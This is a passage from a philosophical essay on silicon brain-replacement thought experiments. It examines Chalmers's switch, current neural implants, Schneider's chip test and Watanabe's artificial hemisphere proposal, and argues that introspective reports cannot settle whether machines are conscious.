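If experience itself affects what people do, a part without experience might lack those effects, which is another reason to doubt that it could do the same job. *On the causal efficacy of qualia* argues that experience does have effects, using an example in which a circuit without experience replaces the brain region responsible for colour perception. The patient can still tell which of two objects is green, but only from a kind of hunch. The paper claims that he would notice this and behave differently.

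The thought experiment doesn't establish this conclusion. If the circuit sends the normal signals, the patient's speech areas will produce the normal explanation, that he can see which object is green. He could call his choice a hunch only if something in his brain had registered the missing colour. The paper assumes that his behaviour would change, which is the point in dispute.

Elsewhere, the paper proposes how the change could occur. Quantum theory often gives only the probabilities of different outcomes, and the paper suggests that qualia influence which outcome happens. It accepts that this would require modifying the Born rule, the standard formula for these probabilities. If the proposal were true, tissue with experience would sometimes send signals that an unconscious circuit would not. The circuit would then fail as a replacement part, and the patient might well notice that something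 was wrong. But physicists have found no such departures from the Born rule, so this is a speculative reason to expect a chip to fail.

A physicalist can accept that experience has effects without expecting a replacement chip to change behaviour, because something unconscious in the chip might cause the same words. Predicting a change requires showing that nothing else could produce all the effects that experience has.

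### What existing implants replace

In 1995 Chalmers observed that people already had prosthetic arms and legs, and he expected prosthetic eyes in the foreseeable future. Surgeons now implant several devices that restore some hearing or sight, but these devices replace much less than the thought experiment requires.

A cochlear implant does the work of the cells in the inner ear that turn sound into nerve signals. A microphone picks up sound, a processor converts it into electrical pulses, and electrodes deliver the pulses to the hearing nerve. Many users can follow ordinary speech, although music often sounds poor to them. Retinal implants replace the function of light-sensitive cells at the back of the eye by stimulating surviving cells in the retina. Newer devices have allowed some people with macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision, to read letters again.

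These devices replace the first stage of a sense, before signals reach the cortex. People who hold the biological view can easily accept that an artificial ear leads to real hearing, because living brain tissue still does everything they think experience requires. Functionalists expect the same result. If a user hears nothing, both groups will suspect a fault in the device or the nerve.

Other experimental implants act on the brain directly. Electrodes in the visual cortex can make blind people see points of light, and some volunteers have recognized simple letters made from them. But the electrodes stimulate living cortex and don't replace it. Memory prostheses come closer to replacing brain tissue, because they calculate an output from the brain's own activity. They record signals from the hippocampus, which is important for forming memories, work out a pattern of stimulation that should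 help, and deliver it back to the hippocampus. In small studies, this has improved some patients' scores on memory tests, but the device still depends on the patient's hippocampus and can't take its place.

No existing implant takes over all the signals that enter and leave a region of cortex. Users can often tell that hearing or sight through an implant differs from the natural kind, and the signals the implant sends also differ from natural ones. Their experience and functioning therefore change together, as both functionalists and defenders of the biological view would expect.

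### A report that everyone can predict

Suppose engineers overcome all these difficulties and install Chalmers's switch and its silicon circuit in his head. Chalmers says there is no point in doing the experiment, because he would certainly report that the apple looked red throughout. He also says the result would be "hard to seriously dispute", though not a proof.

Those remarks are difficult to reconcile. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the silicon circuit preserves the experience of red. If it does, Chalmers will certainly report no change. If it doesn't, he will still certainly report no change. After hearing his report, the probability that the circuit preserves the experience is therefore:

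(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

Chalmers's report makes no difference to the dispute. A functionalist will say that he is right about the apple, while a defender of the biological view will say that he would have given the same report if he were wrong. Chalmers might feel more certain afterwards, but only because he trusts his introspection, and the two sides disagree about whether he should.

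If Chalmers reported a change, both sides would first conclude that the circuits didn't match. The functionalist would look for the signal that differed. The defender of the biological view could suspect that the silicon had also altered his experience, but she couldn't infer this from his report alone, because a faulty circuit made of neurons could cause the same report.

### Schneider's chip test

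The philosopher Susan Schneider proposed in 2019 that people could use introspection to find out whether chips support consciousness. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020) describe her chip test in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*. Doctors temporarily suppress activity in a small part of someone's brain and have a chip take over its function. The person then considers whether any of her experience is missing. If she reports a loss, the doctors stop. Otherwise they continue with other parts until they have replaced the whole brain. Schneider thinks that if the person never detects a loss, we should conclude that the chips support consciousness.

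Schneider thinks the chips will clearly differ from neurons at very small scales, and she leaves open whether they can match the brain's functioning at larger ones. This makes the person's answer less predictable than the report in Chalmers's thought experiment, so we might learn something from the test.

Udell and Schwitzgebel object that the test is unlikely to persuade the only people who need it, those who distrust what someone with a fully silicon brain says about his experience. As with Joe and Robot, these people still have to decide where along the series to start trusting the reports. Starting with small replacements doesn't solve this problem, because people may make a mistake more easily when they slide into it slowly.

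They illustrate the objection with an introspection module, like the one in Schwitzgebel's later paper, and a chip replacing a brain region that normally supports the experience of thirst. A well-designed chip returns the usual signal, so the person judges that she still feels thirst. Schneider admits that engineers could deliberately make "sham" chips that falsely signal that they are conscious, but she thinks this would be difficult and unlikely. The thirst example suggests that a chip could give a false signal without anyone intending it, because an engineer who copied the region's functions would also copy the signals that lead the person to believe she is thirsty.

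Switching the living tissue back on wouldn't help much either. The person might remember that her thirst had felt normal while the chip was working, but that memory would depend on the same signals as her judgement at the time.

A functionalist would expect a person with a good chip to report that nothing is missing. A defender of the biological view could treat that report as weak evidence that the chip preserves experience if she thought losing an experience would sometimes affect a person's judgement. For example, suppose she thinks the person would report no loss 95% of the time if the chip preserved experience and 80% of the time if it did not. If she were 50% confident beforehand that the chip preserved experience, the report would raise her confidence to about 54%. If she thought the loss would have no effect on judgement, the report wouldn't change her confidence.

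If the person says that something is missing, a functionalist will suspect that the chip has failed to copy some function. Schneider likewise holds that one failure might be the engineers' fault, and that only a long record of failures would count against silicon itself. Such a record would encourage defenders of the biological view, but it would also fit Cao's view that silicon fails because it can't do everything neurons do. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to show that the chips had sent the right signals, but then they couldn't explain the complaints.

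### Watanabe's artificial hemisphere

The neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe proposes replacing a whole hemisphere of a person's brain with a machine and finding out whether the person experiences the half of the visual field that the machine handles. *Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis* (Watanabe, 2014) takes the idea from Roger Sperry's work with split-brain patients, whose surgeons had cut the connections between the hemispheres. Sperry observed that each hemisphere then seemed to have its own stream of consciousness.

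His laboratory's page at the University of Tokyo describes the machine as a large network of artificial neurons. Researchers would take its initial connections from maps of real brains and then train it. To join it to the living hemisphere, surgeons would cut the three bundles of fibres that connect the hemispheres and insert a flat sheet of electrodes. Living tissue on the sheet would encourage the cut fibres to grow onto it, so the electrodes could read from and write to them. According to the page, conventional electrodes in the brain's grey matter can't write information well enough for this.

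The subject would then say whether the two halves of her visual field appeared unified. If she said they did, researchers could conclude that the machine was conscious and that its consciousness was linked with the living hemisphere's, according to the abstract of a talk in OIST's *Career Exploration*. In *Creating Conscious Machines*, Watanabe (2024) calls this "seeing for ourselves".

The researchers would do better to replace the right hemisphere, which handles the left half of the visual field, and keep the living left hemisphere, which controls speech in most people. If the machine replaced the left hemisphere, it would produce the report itself, and someone who doubted that the machine was conscious would have no reason to accept that report as evidence.

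Even then, the living hemisphere would learn about the left half of the scene through the electrodes. If it received the signals that a living right hemisphere would have sent, the subject would say that she saw both halves, whether or not the machine had any experience. Zuboff's shell, which replaces a hemisphere, has the same effect, though he thinks it contains no mind. Signals through the electrodes might also lead the living hemisphere to produce the experience of both halves by itself. Watanabe wants the link to imitate the natural connections between the hemispheres, which should make the comparison with an ordinary brain fairer. But this would also make the subject more likely to give a normal report whatever was happening in the machine.

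A functionalist could take a positive report as a sign that the machine had copied enough of a hemisphere's organization, but would want to examine its inner workings before deciding it was conscious. A defender of the biological view could accept that the subject saw both halves but attribute the whole experience to the living hemisphere, or could say the subject was wrong about the left half. Watanabe's conclusion follows only if the subject can't be badly wrong about what she sees and the living hemisphere can't produce the whole experience.

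If the subject reports that the left half of the visual field is missing, the functionalist will suspect the electrodes or the machine's design. The defender of the biological view can say she expected the machine to produce no experience, but this doesn't explain how the living hemisphere could detect that. Both would have to look for a difference between the machine's signals and those of a living hemisphere. Watanabe's machine is not an exact copy of a hemisphere, so there could be many differences, and engineers could use the reports to learn which designs worked better.
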